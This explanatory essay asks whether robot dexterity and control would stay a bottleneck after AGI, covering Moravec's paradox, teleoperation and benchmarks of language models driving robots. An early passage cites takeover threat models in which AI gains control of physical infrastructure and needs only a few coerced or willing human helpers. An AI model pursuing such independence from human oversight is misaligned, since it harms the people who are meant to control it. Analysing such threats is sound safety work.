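# Whether robot dexterity and control would remain a bottleneck after AGI

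## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that can do any job a person can do at a computer. Writers on AGI disagree about how soon after its arrival robots would do manual work about as well as people. Some expect it to happen almost immediately, and others expect it to take years.

Binder (2026) takes the first view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that hardware is not what limits robots. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* takes the second. It argues that robots lack training data, that their hands are weak and have little sense of touch, and that developing better hands would require prototyping and wear testing, which a very capable AI could shorten but not skip.

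The length of the delay matters because an AI without capable robots depends on people to build and repair the machines it runs on. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that many routes to AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, so faster physical growth could bring a takeover sooner. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Lee and Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, about when AI systems could sustain themselves without people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and wants someone to track how fast the number falls. Once AI systems need only a few thousand people, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough.

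Even during a long delay, the physical world would keep changing. Forethought expects a first phase in which AI directs human manual workers, and estimates the gain in physical output, very roughly, at tenfold. Cotra also leaves open the possibility of bypassing robots with tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

### AGI and its rival definitions

AGI here means an AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. It could keep accounts, write software or design a gearbox, but it need not have a body. Superintelligence is a much higher standard. One common definition, which *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists among many others, requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

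Some definitions of AGI settle the robot question by requiring physical skills. To pass the coffee test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. If AGI must pass this test, a fairly capable household robot cannot arrive after AGI. In contrast, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. It scores an AI on ten cognitive abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. The闭 closest these come to movement is the speed and accuracy of moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, so an AI could score 100% without ever having lifted an object.

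*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats the choice of whether to include bodies in a definition of AGI as a value judgement about which work counts. Two forecasters who make this choice differently can agree on every date in the future of robotics and still disagree about whether robots lag behind AGI. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, Steve Newman's newsletter on AI, one participant pointed out that more than a quarter of US GDP comes from industries that rely on physical labour, so AGI as the newsletter had defined it depended on a further claim, that highly capable robots would follow AI for knowledge work "within a few years at most". The person who replied gave some reasons for the claim, then conceded that they were "handwaving".

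Binder is more optimistic about robots than Inference Magazine, despite assuming less about AI's capabilities. Binder assumes no superintelligence and no new technology, and still expects machines to take over physical production. Inference Magazine grants a superintelligence that produces entirely realistic simulations and finds the best learning algorithm for current hardware, but still expects the resulting robots to fall short of the full range of human tasks. They disagree about robots' bodies, so a stronger definition of AGI would not remove the disagreement.

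### How a robot works

A robot arm lifting a paper cup relies on sensors. Cameras capture the cup, encoders measure the angle of each joint, and on some robots force or touch sensors register contact. A program turns these readings into movement commands. Roboticists call this program the policy, and today it is usually a trained neural network.

The commands go to the actuators, the parts that produce motion or force. A typical actuator is an electric motor with a gearbox. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) explains that a motor spins fast but with little turning force, and that the gearbox, or reducer, trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. It puts the number of reducers in a typical humanoid at 20 to 40. The end effector, the part at the end of the arm, may be a hand, a two-fingered gripper or a tool such as a welding torch.

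Then the cycle repeats. If the cup starts to buckle as the fingers close, the sensors detect the change and the next command loosens the grip. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on the field, includes this continuous feedback in its definition of physical AI. Most industrial robots use little of it. They repeat a script, such as welding the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, which works because engineers have arranged for every frame to arrive in the same place. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance in place of the policy, which makes it possible to test the robot's body separately from its software.

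Cotra asks whether humanoid robots are of little use today because they have bad brains or because they have bad bodies. She leans towards brains, which in a robot means the policy. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, puts more weight on the body, especially the hand. The two are hard to separate because responding to pressure, for example, requires both a sensor that measures it and a policy that uses the measurement.

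### Moving about, handling things, and doing either dependably

Locomotion is the movement of a robot's whole body from place to place. Manipulation is grasping, moving, joining and otherwise handling objects, and dexterity is skill at varied manipulation that needs fine control of motion and force. Progress in either locomotion or manipulation is weak evidence of progress in the other. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI of what robots could do without human control, found that robots were already delivering food, carrying goods through warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure as commercial services, but that most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects were still at the laboratory stage.

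Lee explains that dancing and other large movements are "just physics", whereas picking up a fragile object requires exactly the right amount of force. Scientific American similarly contrasts a robot's ability to do parkour with its inability to wash dishes. Much work also doesn't require legs. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that a robot on wheels can carry more and is less likely to fall, but handles stairs, clutter and awkward cupboards less well.

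A robot filmed doing a task once may be far from doing it commercially. Newman warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet do. Rivière and Denain therefore grade each task on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. In February 2026, they rated assembling IKEA furniture as early research. They rated sorting packages on a conveyor belt as validated in the lab, based on an hour of uncut video in which a humanoid from Figure handled packages with about 95% accuracy, about four times slower than a human worker. They rated picking warehouse goods of varying weight and fragility as production deployment, with reliability above 99%.

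Most of the demonstrations lacked transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks absent from the training data. Rivière and Denain call this the main bottleneck. Robots need little transfer in a warehouse, because its owner controls the surroundings, but they need much more in a home or on a building site.

Any delay after AGI therefore has to be measured for a particular task. It is zero for picking goods in a warehouse, which robots can already do, but it could be long for rewiring an old building.

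### Three delays

Three things could keep robots from doing a job after AGI arrives. People and AIs might still have to learn how to control existing robot bodies, they might have to design better ones, and they would have to manufacture enough of them. The capability lag covers the first two. It is the time between AGI and knowing how to build and control robots that can do a given physical task. The production lag is the further time needed to make enough of those robots. Whether dexterity and control would remain a bottleneck is a question about the capability lag only.

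Forecasts often combine capability and production. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Most of that time is for production, but part is for engineering robots to last, which is a matter of capability. Denain and Rivière isolate production by supposing that a leap in robot capabilities sets off a rush of demand at the end of 2027, with ordinary human engineers and managers in charge. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable three years into the rush, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025.

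The total delay depends on whether the individual delays add up or overlap. Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2030, and the job is replacing worn parts in factory machines. Suppose also that learning to control existing robots takes two years, designing a good enough hand takes three, and getting from the first order for a robot factory to the millionth robot takes three.

If each step starts only when the previous one is finished, control is ready in 2032, the hand in 2035 and the million robots in 2038. The capability lag is then five years and the production lag is three.

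If the steps overlap instead, work on the hand begins in 2030 alongside the work on control and ends in 2033, and the skills learned on the old hand carry over to the new one. Investors order factories in 2031, before the hand is finished, because legs, arms and motors do not depend on it. The million robots arrive in 2034. The capability lag is now three years and the production lag one, which is half the earlier total, although no step is faster. Finishing the hand a year early would gain nothing, because the factories could not deliver before 2034. Finishing it three years late would leave a million robots without hands until 2036. If someone redesigned the factory machines so that a simple gripper could change the parts, the schedule would no longer depend on the hand, and the capability lag would fall to two years.

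### What a long capability lag depends on

The case for a lag of many years draws on seven claims, and few writers lean on all of them equally.

- Robots are hard for AI in general. This is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as folding clothes, are hard for machines, and the reverse. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever checked it.
- Data are scarce. Language models learned from an enormous stock of existing text, and robots have no comparable record of movement to learn from.
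- Simulation cannot replace the missing data. A simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster than a real one, but friction and soft materials can defeat it when it meets the real world.
- Hands are inadequate. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, is the best-known advocate of this claim. Newman adds that some robot hands match the human hand on one attribute or another, such as the number of joints, but none comes close on the whole combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability.
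- Physical experiments are slow. To learn whether a touch sensor survives a month of hard use, Inference Magazine argues, a simulation is an imperfect substitute for using it hard for a month.
- Reliability takes years. Lee contrasts a prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days with a human body that can work for decades.
- The work cannot be arranged to avoid dexterity. Binder denies this: production calls for dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands, and a robot arm can carry a tool directly instead of gripping it. Even Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

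The claims depend on one another. Scarce data would cause little delay if robots could practice in simulation instead. Poor hands matter only for work that nobody can rearrange to suit a gripper. The speed of experiments determines how long most of the other obstacles would last, because an AI that could do ten years of robotics research in one would also shorten the wait for data and better hands. Reliability depends less on the other obstacles and could cause a delay even if robots learned every skill quickly. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

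Moravec's paradox is the broadest of the seven and the hardest to classify. If scarce data and poor hands fully explain why robots have lagged, the paradox is only a name for the resulting pattern. It is a separate reason only if controlling a body would be harder for an AI than office work even with plentiful data and a good hand.

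## Moravec's paradox as a reason to expect a lag

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the 1980s. The observation is now called Moravec's paradox, and people still cite it as a reason to expect that robotics will stay hard.

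### Moravec's explanation

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recounts that researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best programs for controlling an arm took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players as long as someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

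Moravec's explanation starts from natural selection. For hundreds of millions of years, survival depended on seeing and moving well, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. People use these inherited abilities without conscious effort, so they don't think of picking up a cup as an achievement. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Selection has had little time to improve it, so people do it slowly and badly, and they wrongly assume that the difficulty lies in the task itself. Human performance is therefore a much lower standard for a machine to meet in chess than in handling cups.

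Moravec (2000) argues in *Ripples and Puddles* that a clerk doing sums uses only a small part of the brain. The work is tiring because the clerk has to ignore the noise down the hall, the smell of the ink and worries about the family, all of which would have been useful for an alert ancestor to notice. Pascal's calculator needed only a few cogwheels to add better than a person because it did not have to filter out distractions.

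Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, also estimates the gap in computing power between computers and the brain. He starts with the retina, which detects edges and motion in about a million places ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes more than a billion instructions a second. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, which he admits is risky, gives about 100 trillion instructions a second. A 1999 personal computer was a million times slower. Closing that gap would take about twenty doublings, and computing power for a given price was then doubling roughly every year, so he expected it to close in two or three decades.

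Moravec did not think robots would take long to match human motor skills just because those skills took long to evolve. He compared the growth of computer memory since the 1940s with the growth of the largest nervous systems in the fossil record, and found that computers gained about as much in a decade as animals had in 100 million years. He expected robots to see, move and learn before they could reason like people. In 1991, he predicted that robots would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients between 2000 and 2010, and that robots that reason would arrive in the 2030s.

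### Erdil's ranking of tasks

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) uses the evolutionary explanation to rank jobs by how soon AI will do them. Erdil first considers what evolution could have optimised. Recording the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds less than one gigabyte, so genes cannot contain a person's skills. They can specify the brain's layout, its learning method and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

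The brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Over the billion or so seconds before the age of 30, that comes to between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training. Leading AI systems already use more computation than this and far more data. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks people still do better.

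Erdil expects those algorithms to be best for skills that are old and that also made a large difference to survival or reproduction. The second condition addresses a weakness in Moravec's account, which doesn't explain why computers exchange information far faster than people do even though basic communication is very old. Erdil argues that being good at communicating brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it, so selection did little to improve it. Perception and movement meet both conditions, but abstract reasoning is too recent.

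We can't directly measure how strongly evolution selected for a plumber's skills, so Erdil proposes using how much people differ as a proxy. Long and strong selection leaves people much alike. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. The wider the gap between the median person and the best after equal training, the sooner AI should take over the task.

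By this reasoning, AI would first automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, along with software engineering, writing, music, digital art and much of the remote work of senior managers. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later. Teachers and pharmacists also usually work in person, but their jobs need little dexterity, so the argument gives no reason to expect a delay for them. AI would automate tasks with plentiful training data sooner. Erdil calls this picture speculative and gives no dates.

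The order has held up so far. In September 2026, Newman observed that virtually all visible progress in AI was still in knowledge work.

### Narayanan's objections

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the pattern comes from the choice of examples. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and look for a negative correlation. Nobody has done this. AI researchers are drawn to tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, because people's ability to do them proves that a solution exists. Companies invest in tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, because the results are useful. Tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, interest nobody. Tasks that seem hard for both, such as predicting stock prices,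 rarely come up because there is so little progress on them.

Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of these four groups. Knowing whether a task is easy for people then doesn't help you predict whether it is hard for AI, because half of the tasks in either case are hard for AI. But if you leave out the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, all the remaining tasks fit the paradox.

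This objection is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a general law. If nobody has tried to automate a task, a child's ability to do it is poor evidence that AI can't. The objection is weaker against a claim about jobs, because people pay for cooking and plumbing whether or not AI researchers find them interesting.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate, new and shallow skill. Moravec's examples of successful reasoning included STRIPS, a program from the 1970s that planned how to stack blocks. Such programs worked only in closed worlds with complete rules. Reasoning about law or medicine needs common sense, which believers in the paradox count among the hard skills. Narayanan suggests that feedback may matter more than evolution in determining which skills are hard for AI. The result of a chess game is available immediately, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments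 quickly and accurately. AI's success in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Moravec's. Many physical tasks are easy to check too, but each attempt takes real time on a real robot.

His most damaging example is computer vision. Seeing is one of the oldest human skills, and selection for it was intense. Until about 2012, computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox. Then deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, made AI much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but lacked graphics processors to run them on. Knowing how long animals have had eyes would not have helped anyone predict this advance.

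The episode counts against only some of what Moravec believed. He had said that vision needed far more computing power, and it later got a large increase. Vision also isn't fully solved. Newman points out that robots still have trouble picking out an object in a crowded scene and working out where to grasp it.

### Mathematics, kitchens and sprinting

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) notes that by late 2025 language models could solve olympiad problems at gold-medal level. In 2026, AI proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But in February 2026, Rivière and Denain could find no robot that had made pasta or a salad, apart from specialised kitchen machines.

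Moravec's explanation would lead one to expect that order, but running does not fit it. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in under nine seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds, according to Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter.

Running is ancient, it mattered for survival, and people differ in it less than one might think. A reader commenting on a repost of Erdil's essay calculated that an ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only four and a half times as long as the fastest runner takes. The same person would not beat a top chess player even with four and a half times as long to think. Erdil's proxy therefore implies that running should be among the last things to automate. That is wrong, and age alone also gives the wrong answer, because animals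 were running long before any of them used tools, which implies that running should be harder to automate than tool use.

Fortune (2025) reported that robots can do backflips, yet many still struggle to climb stairs. This fits the popular summary of the paradox, that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. It fits the evolutionary explanation less well, because a backflip relies on balance and coordination, which evolution is supposed to have made hard to copy.

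Roboticists have a simpler explanation, which is that the ground doesn't move. "The floor doesn't do anything," one robotics executive told Understanding AI, and this also makes running easier to simulate. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) similarly contrasts a predictable running track with a T-shirt, which changes shape when someone lifts a corner. On this account, objects that move and deform are hard for robots to handle, however long people's ancestors have been handling them.

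Even for tasks that involve handling objects, the paradox has been a poor guide to the speed of progress. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 everyday tasks meant to be too hard for robots of the time. Within three and a half months, the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them, including washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich, though its robots succeeded only about half the time. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch.

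Holson's second list, from January 2026, has lasted longer. The new tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* include helping someone carry a coffee table through a door, taking out the trash, getting into a car and buckling up, and frying an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them.

### Later, or much later

People who cite the paradox often merge the claim that AI will master physical skills after office work with the claim that it will do so long after. The record supports the first claim for handling objects, but not for running. Supporting the second would also require a way to convert evolutionary time into years of research.

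Moravec tried to work out how long the lag would last and got a short answer, but his account turned out to be incomplete. Erdil estimates that a single H100, a common AI chip, has about the raw processing power of a human brain. By that estimate, the millionfold shortage of computing ended roughly when Moravec predicted. Robots still cannot make a salad, so the length of the lag depends on what else they lack.

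Physical Intelligence, which develops robot models and so has an interest in the answer, thinks the lag is mostly due to a lack of data. People don't post detailed instructions for moving your arm to scrub a pan, because everyone already knows how and can't put it into words. Moravec's point that these skills are unconscious thus helps explain why the text that language models learn from contains so little about them. In the company's tests, a model that had not first trained on a broad range of robot data completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the company's own model. If data are the main thing missing, the lag will last as long as it takes to collect them, and how long ago a skill evolved won't help predict it.

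Erdil's argument gives a better reason to expect a long lag. If evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's algorithms for movement, researchers might need a long time to find anything as good. But AI learned to recognise objects without anyone first working out how the brain does it. Erdil also concedes that evolution may have settled on the best design early and made no improvements after that.

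The ranking gives some reason to doubt a very long lag, because it puts AI research among the first tasks to be automated. If it is right, AI will be doing robotics research by the time plumbing is next to be automated. Robots took decades to get from fumbling with blocks to what they can do today, but people did that work, often in small numbers and with weak computers. As late as 2000, Moravec counted only a few dozen small research groups working on robots that could find their own way through unfamiliar surroundings. The pace of that work is weak evidence of how quickly or slowly a very large number of AI researchers would make progress.

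Those who expect a long delay also point to robots' bodies. Understanding AI lists overheating motors among the obstacles to useful humanoids, and estimates that overcoming all of them will take many years, "maybe even decades". But the paradox concerns only a robot's mind, and in 2000 Moravec assumed that engineers could already build "mechanical bodies adequate for manual work".

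## Whether an AI that can do remote work can also operate robots

People already do some physical work remotely, by driving robots. An AI that can do any remote job should be able to do this one too, and if it can, nobody has to solve robot control as a separate problem. Binder's case for a short delay starts from this argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can do the task by driving a certain robot from a distance.
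2. People learn to drive an unfamiliar machine passably in a few hours and proficiently in months.
3. AGI would learn to drive it at least as well.
4. Therefore AGI could do the task with that robot, after little practice.

A reader commenting on the essay in Inference Magazine argued more bluntly that people get good at a teleoperated robot after "hours not years of practice", so an AI that couldn't do the same would hardly be the product of an intelligence explosion. The reader imagined AIs operating the robots directly, whereas the essay had imagined them researching better algorithms for robots.

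The argument concerns control only. It can't shorten a delay that comes from weak hands or a shortage of robots.

### What people have done with teleoperated robots

Since the 1940s, nuclear workers have handled radioactive material by moving handles on one side of a thick wall while mechanical arms copy the movements on the other. In 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. More recently, an operator in a virtual-reality headset used NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid from 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. Google's workers drove robots through kitchen tasks, such as opening drawers, more than 130,000 times to collect training data (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*).

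When a person succeeds at a task by teleoperation, the robot's joints, motors and grippers must be good enough for it, because the person supplied only the control. The body may be good enough even if the person fails, because the operator sees through a few cameras, usually can't feel what the robot touches, and has to translate hand movements to a gripper of a different shape. A better controller might do more with the same machine, so what people have done by teleoperation is a lower bound on what its body can do. Newman's warning about robot videos matters less here, since even one success in a hundred attempts shows that the body can do the task.

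So far, the bound covers only a narrow range of tasks. Binder notes that operators of household robots have mostly done light chores, slowly and clumsily, with no power tools or digging, and that one can learn little from choreographed videos about how often the machines break down. Even if a robot can do a task, it may be too slow to be worth running, for example if it takes an hour to fold laundry that a person folds in five minutes.

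### Whether driving robots is remote work

If AGI means AI that can do essentially all remote work, and operating robots remotely counts as remote work, then AGI can operate robots by definition. Defining AGI this way, like requiring it to pass the coffee test, changes when we say AGI has arrived but doesn't make robots start work any sooner.

Binder thinks an AI that can do all remote work could probably also operate machines, because that work already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job. He accepts that an AI could in principle do programming and paperwork but not operate machines.

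*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, provides some evidence that an AI that can do remote work can also operate robots. Among 21 language models, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

The newest models fit the pattern less well. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which is about nine times the odds, and its general intelligence scores don't explain the difference either. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at coding than Gemini 4 Argon but rates only 70 points higher with robots. Playground suspects that some labs now train their models specifically for robot use, though its data can't confirm this. If it is right, skill with robots comes partly from general ability and partly from extra training. The extra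 training doesn't seem to take long, since OpenAI's best rating rose 317 points in the two and a half months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model can also choose the right action in a written scenario but misjudge its surroundings when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the written scenarios, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate isn't typical, but the contrast is a reason not to infer skill with robots from skill with text.

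### Practice and the experience behind it

A person who learns to drive a digger in an afternoon has spent decades handling solid objects and, as Erdil argues, may have inherited useful learning methods from evolution. A few hours of practice may be enough only because of that background, so an AI that has never handled an object could need far more.

An AI that can do remote work can make up for some of its missing physical experience with second-hand information. Google's RT-2, a language model with further training on robot movements, could move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, although she did not appear in its robot data. In September 2026, Wenli Xiao, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon, gave GPT-6 Astra a recording of a person doing a new task. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), the model then did the task with a robot arm on the first attempt.

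Second-hand knowledge has gaps, though. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a language model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. The researchers then told it to grip the handles, an instruction few adults would need, and it lifted the pot properly with both hands.

The benefit today's models get from practice varies a lot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models a map of an L-shaped hallway and asked for a complete list of movement commands for a robot dog, with no camera to correct mistakes. Most models struggled at first. Claude Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run, and others improved over several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a trial even after twenty practice runs.

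Berman and colleagues also deleted most of the models' earlier history partway through tasks with a robot arm. This usually made little difference, which suggests the models were learning mainly from their last few steps. People who become proficient over months must learn in some other way.

Binder can reply that AGI would have to learn over months as well, because many remote jobs take that long to master. Unlike people, it could also share one copy's experience with all the others, perhaps even on different robots. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, reports that Google's model could do tasks on a humanoid called Apollo after training on them only with ALOHA 2, a two-armed tabletop robot. If a person needs 2,000 hours to master a machine, 1,000 robots could log that many in two hours, but they would learn less because they would all make the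 same beginner's mistakes instead of improving along the way as a person does.

### Tasks that people do by feel

Most teleoperated robots give the operator little or no sense of touch, but this matters less than one might expect. People whose fingertips are numbed by anaesthetic grip harder and fumble quick movements, but they can still hold a glass filled to the brim without spilling it. People with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, use them to farm and weld.

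Sight can replace some of the missing information. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that a robot spreading peanut butter judges the force by watching the knife bend and the bread squash.

Watching doesn't help when the camera can't see the work, as with a connector behind a flange or a bolt deep inside a cabinet. A person on site does these jobs by feel. An operator driving a robot without touch may not be able to do them at all. If so, the argument gives no reason to think AGI could do them with the same robot. Binder concedes these jobs are plausibly where automation will lag longest.

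### The problem of speed

A policy that issues 100 commands a second has 10 milliseconds for each. A large language model may take three seconds to answer, during which the robot needs 300 commands. A cup that slips off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so it might fall and break between one image the model receives and the next.

Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Even without reasoning first, current language models produce only one every two and a half to five seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. In their tests, they therefore paused the simulation while the model chose each move. Speed was not the models' only limitation, because even with these pauses no model got a humanoid to its feet, and the best model completed only 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks when it directed a robot arm move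 by move.

The problem is clear when the robot cannot pause. Huxiu describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra walk a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted five seconds.

People couldn't do this either, because they need about a fifth of a second to react to something they see. They can drive a humanoid because its own software keeps it upright and works out the joint angles that will put a hand in the right place. A fair test of the teleoperation argument would give the AI the same help. Slowness also matters less for an arm bolted to a bench, which can wait for its next command, than for a walking robot, which falls over if it has to wait.

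The usual remedy is to put a slow planner above a fast policy, as Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 does. When asked to sort rubbish, its planner looks up the local recycling rules, plans what to do with each object, and passes one step at a time to a second model in ordinary language. The second model, a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns the instruction and the camera images into motor commands. VLAs are a common type of robot foundation model. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) describes a similar division of labour at the robot company Figure, whose Helix system has a planner of only seven billion parameters, which can respond faster than a larger one.

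Google had earlier tried doing without the second model. Its RT-2 model ran in a data centre and sent gripper positions straight to the robot. The largest and most capable version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

Two-level control fixes the timing problem, but it weakens the teleoperation argument because the dexterity must come from the fast policy. Even if a planner gives every step of tying a shoelace correctly, the robot will fail if the fast policy can't pinch and pull the lace. Being able to do remote work doesn't give an AI such a policy, so a person or an AI still has to train one.

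Experiments that combine both levels support this. When Berman and colleagues let language models accept, change or replace the moves that a VLA proposed, the models did far better than on their own. On familiar tasks, every model still did worse than the VLA alone, because it overrode good moves. The models were most useful on tasks that the VLA could not do. Mythos Preview succeeded a significant part of the time on three tasks that the VLA could never complete by itself.

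Binder has two answers to the objection. First, most skilled hand movements, such as a grasp or a small adjustment, take only a second or two, so a fleet of robots or a simulator could practise them in vast numbers. Second, future models may run fast enough to do without a separate policy. Alternatively, the language model can write a control program that then runs at full speed without it. Several models in Berman and colleagues' tests kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds this way. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that CaP-Agent0, a system that writes such programs, matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

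### Language models at the controls

Sharrock and colleagues at the company Andon Labs tested planning by itself. They used a small wheeled robot with no arms, so that neither dexterity nor quick reactions mattered. A language model steered it with commands such as driving a set distance, turning, going to a point on a map, taking a photo and sending a message. The tasks were five subtasks of delivering butter and one complete delivery, and each model attempted each task five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the layout of the building drove the same robot with the same commands through a web page.

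| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where to | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer confirms the pick-up | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

No single model achieved all of these results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, averaging 40%, compared with 95% for the people. The individual figures are rough because there were so few attempts, but the gap is too wide to be luck. The models often planned routes in a straight line, ignoring walls. Claude Opus 4.1 turned back and forth to get a better look at a bag, lost track of where it was and gave up. A version of Gemini that Google had adapted for robots scored 27%, lower than the general model.

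Andon Labs' *LLM robots can't pass butter* describes a robot that could solve mathematics problems beyond anyone at the company but kept driving off the stairs. The results, from October 2025, count against the premise that an AI capable of remote work will also be good at operating robots, at least for the models of that time. Andon Labs thought language models would most likely never do low-level control.

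That expectation lasted less than a year. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify exact gripper positions, and Williams reports that it briefly led the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of models built for robots. In tests that Huxiu describes, it put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 attempts. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had it control a two-armed robot from camera images. On a test of selecting the right object, it succeeded 90% of the time, at about $5 an attempt, while conventional control software succeeded 30% of the time.

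Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes. Astra is also too big to run on board a robot, so one that depended on it would need a smaller local model in case its internet connection failed.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes closer to testing how a person learns an unfamiliar machine. Language models controlled a simulated humanoid with two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given tune on a toy piano,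 adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had delivered.

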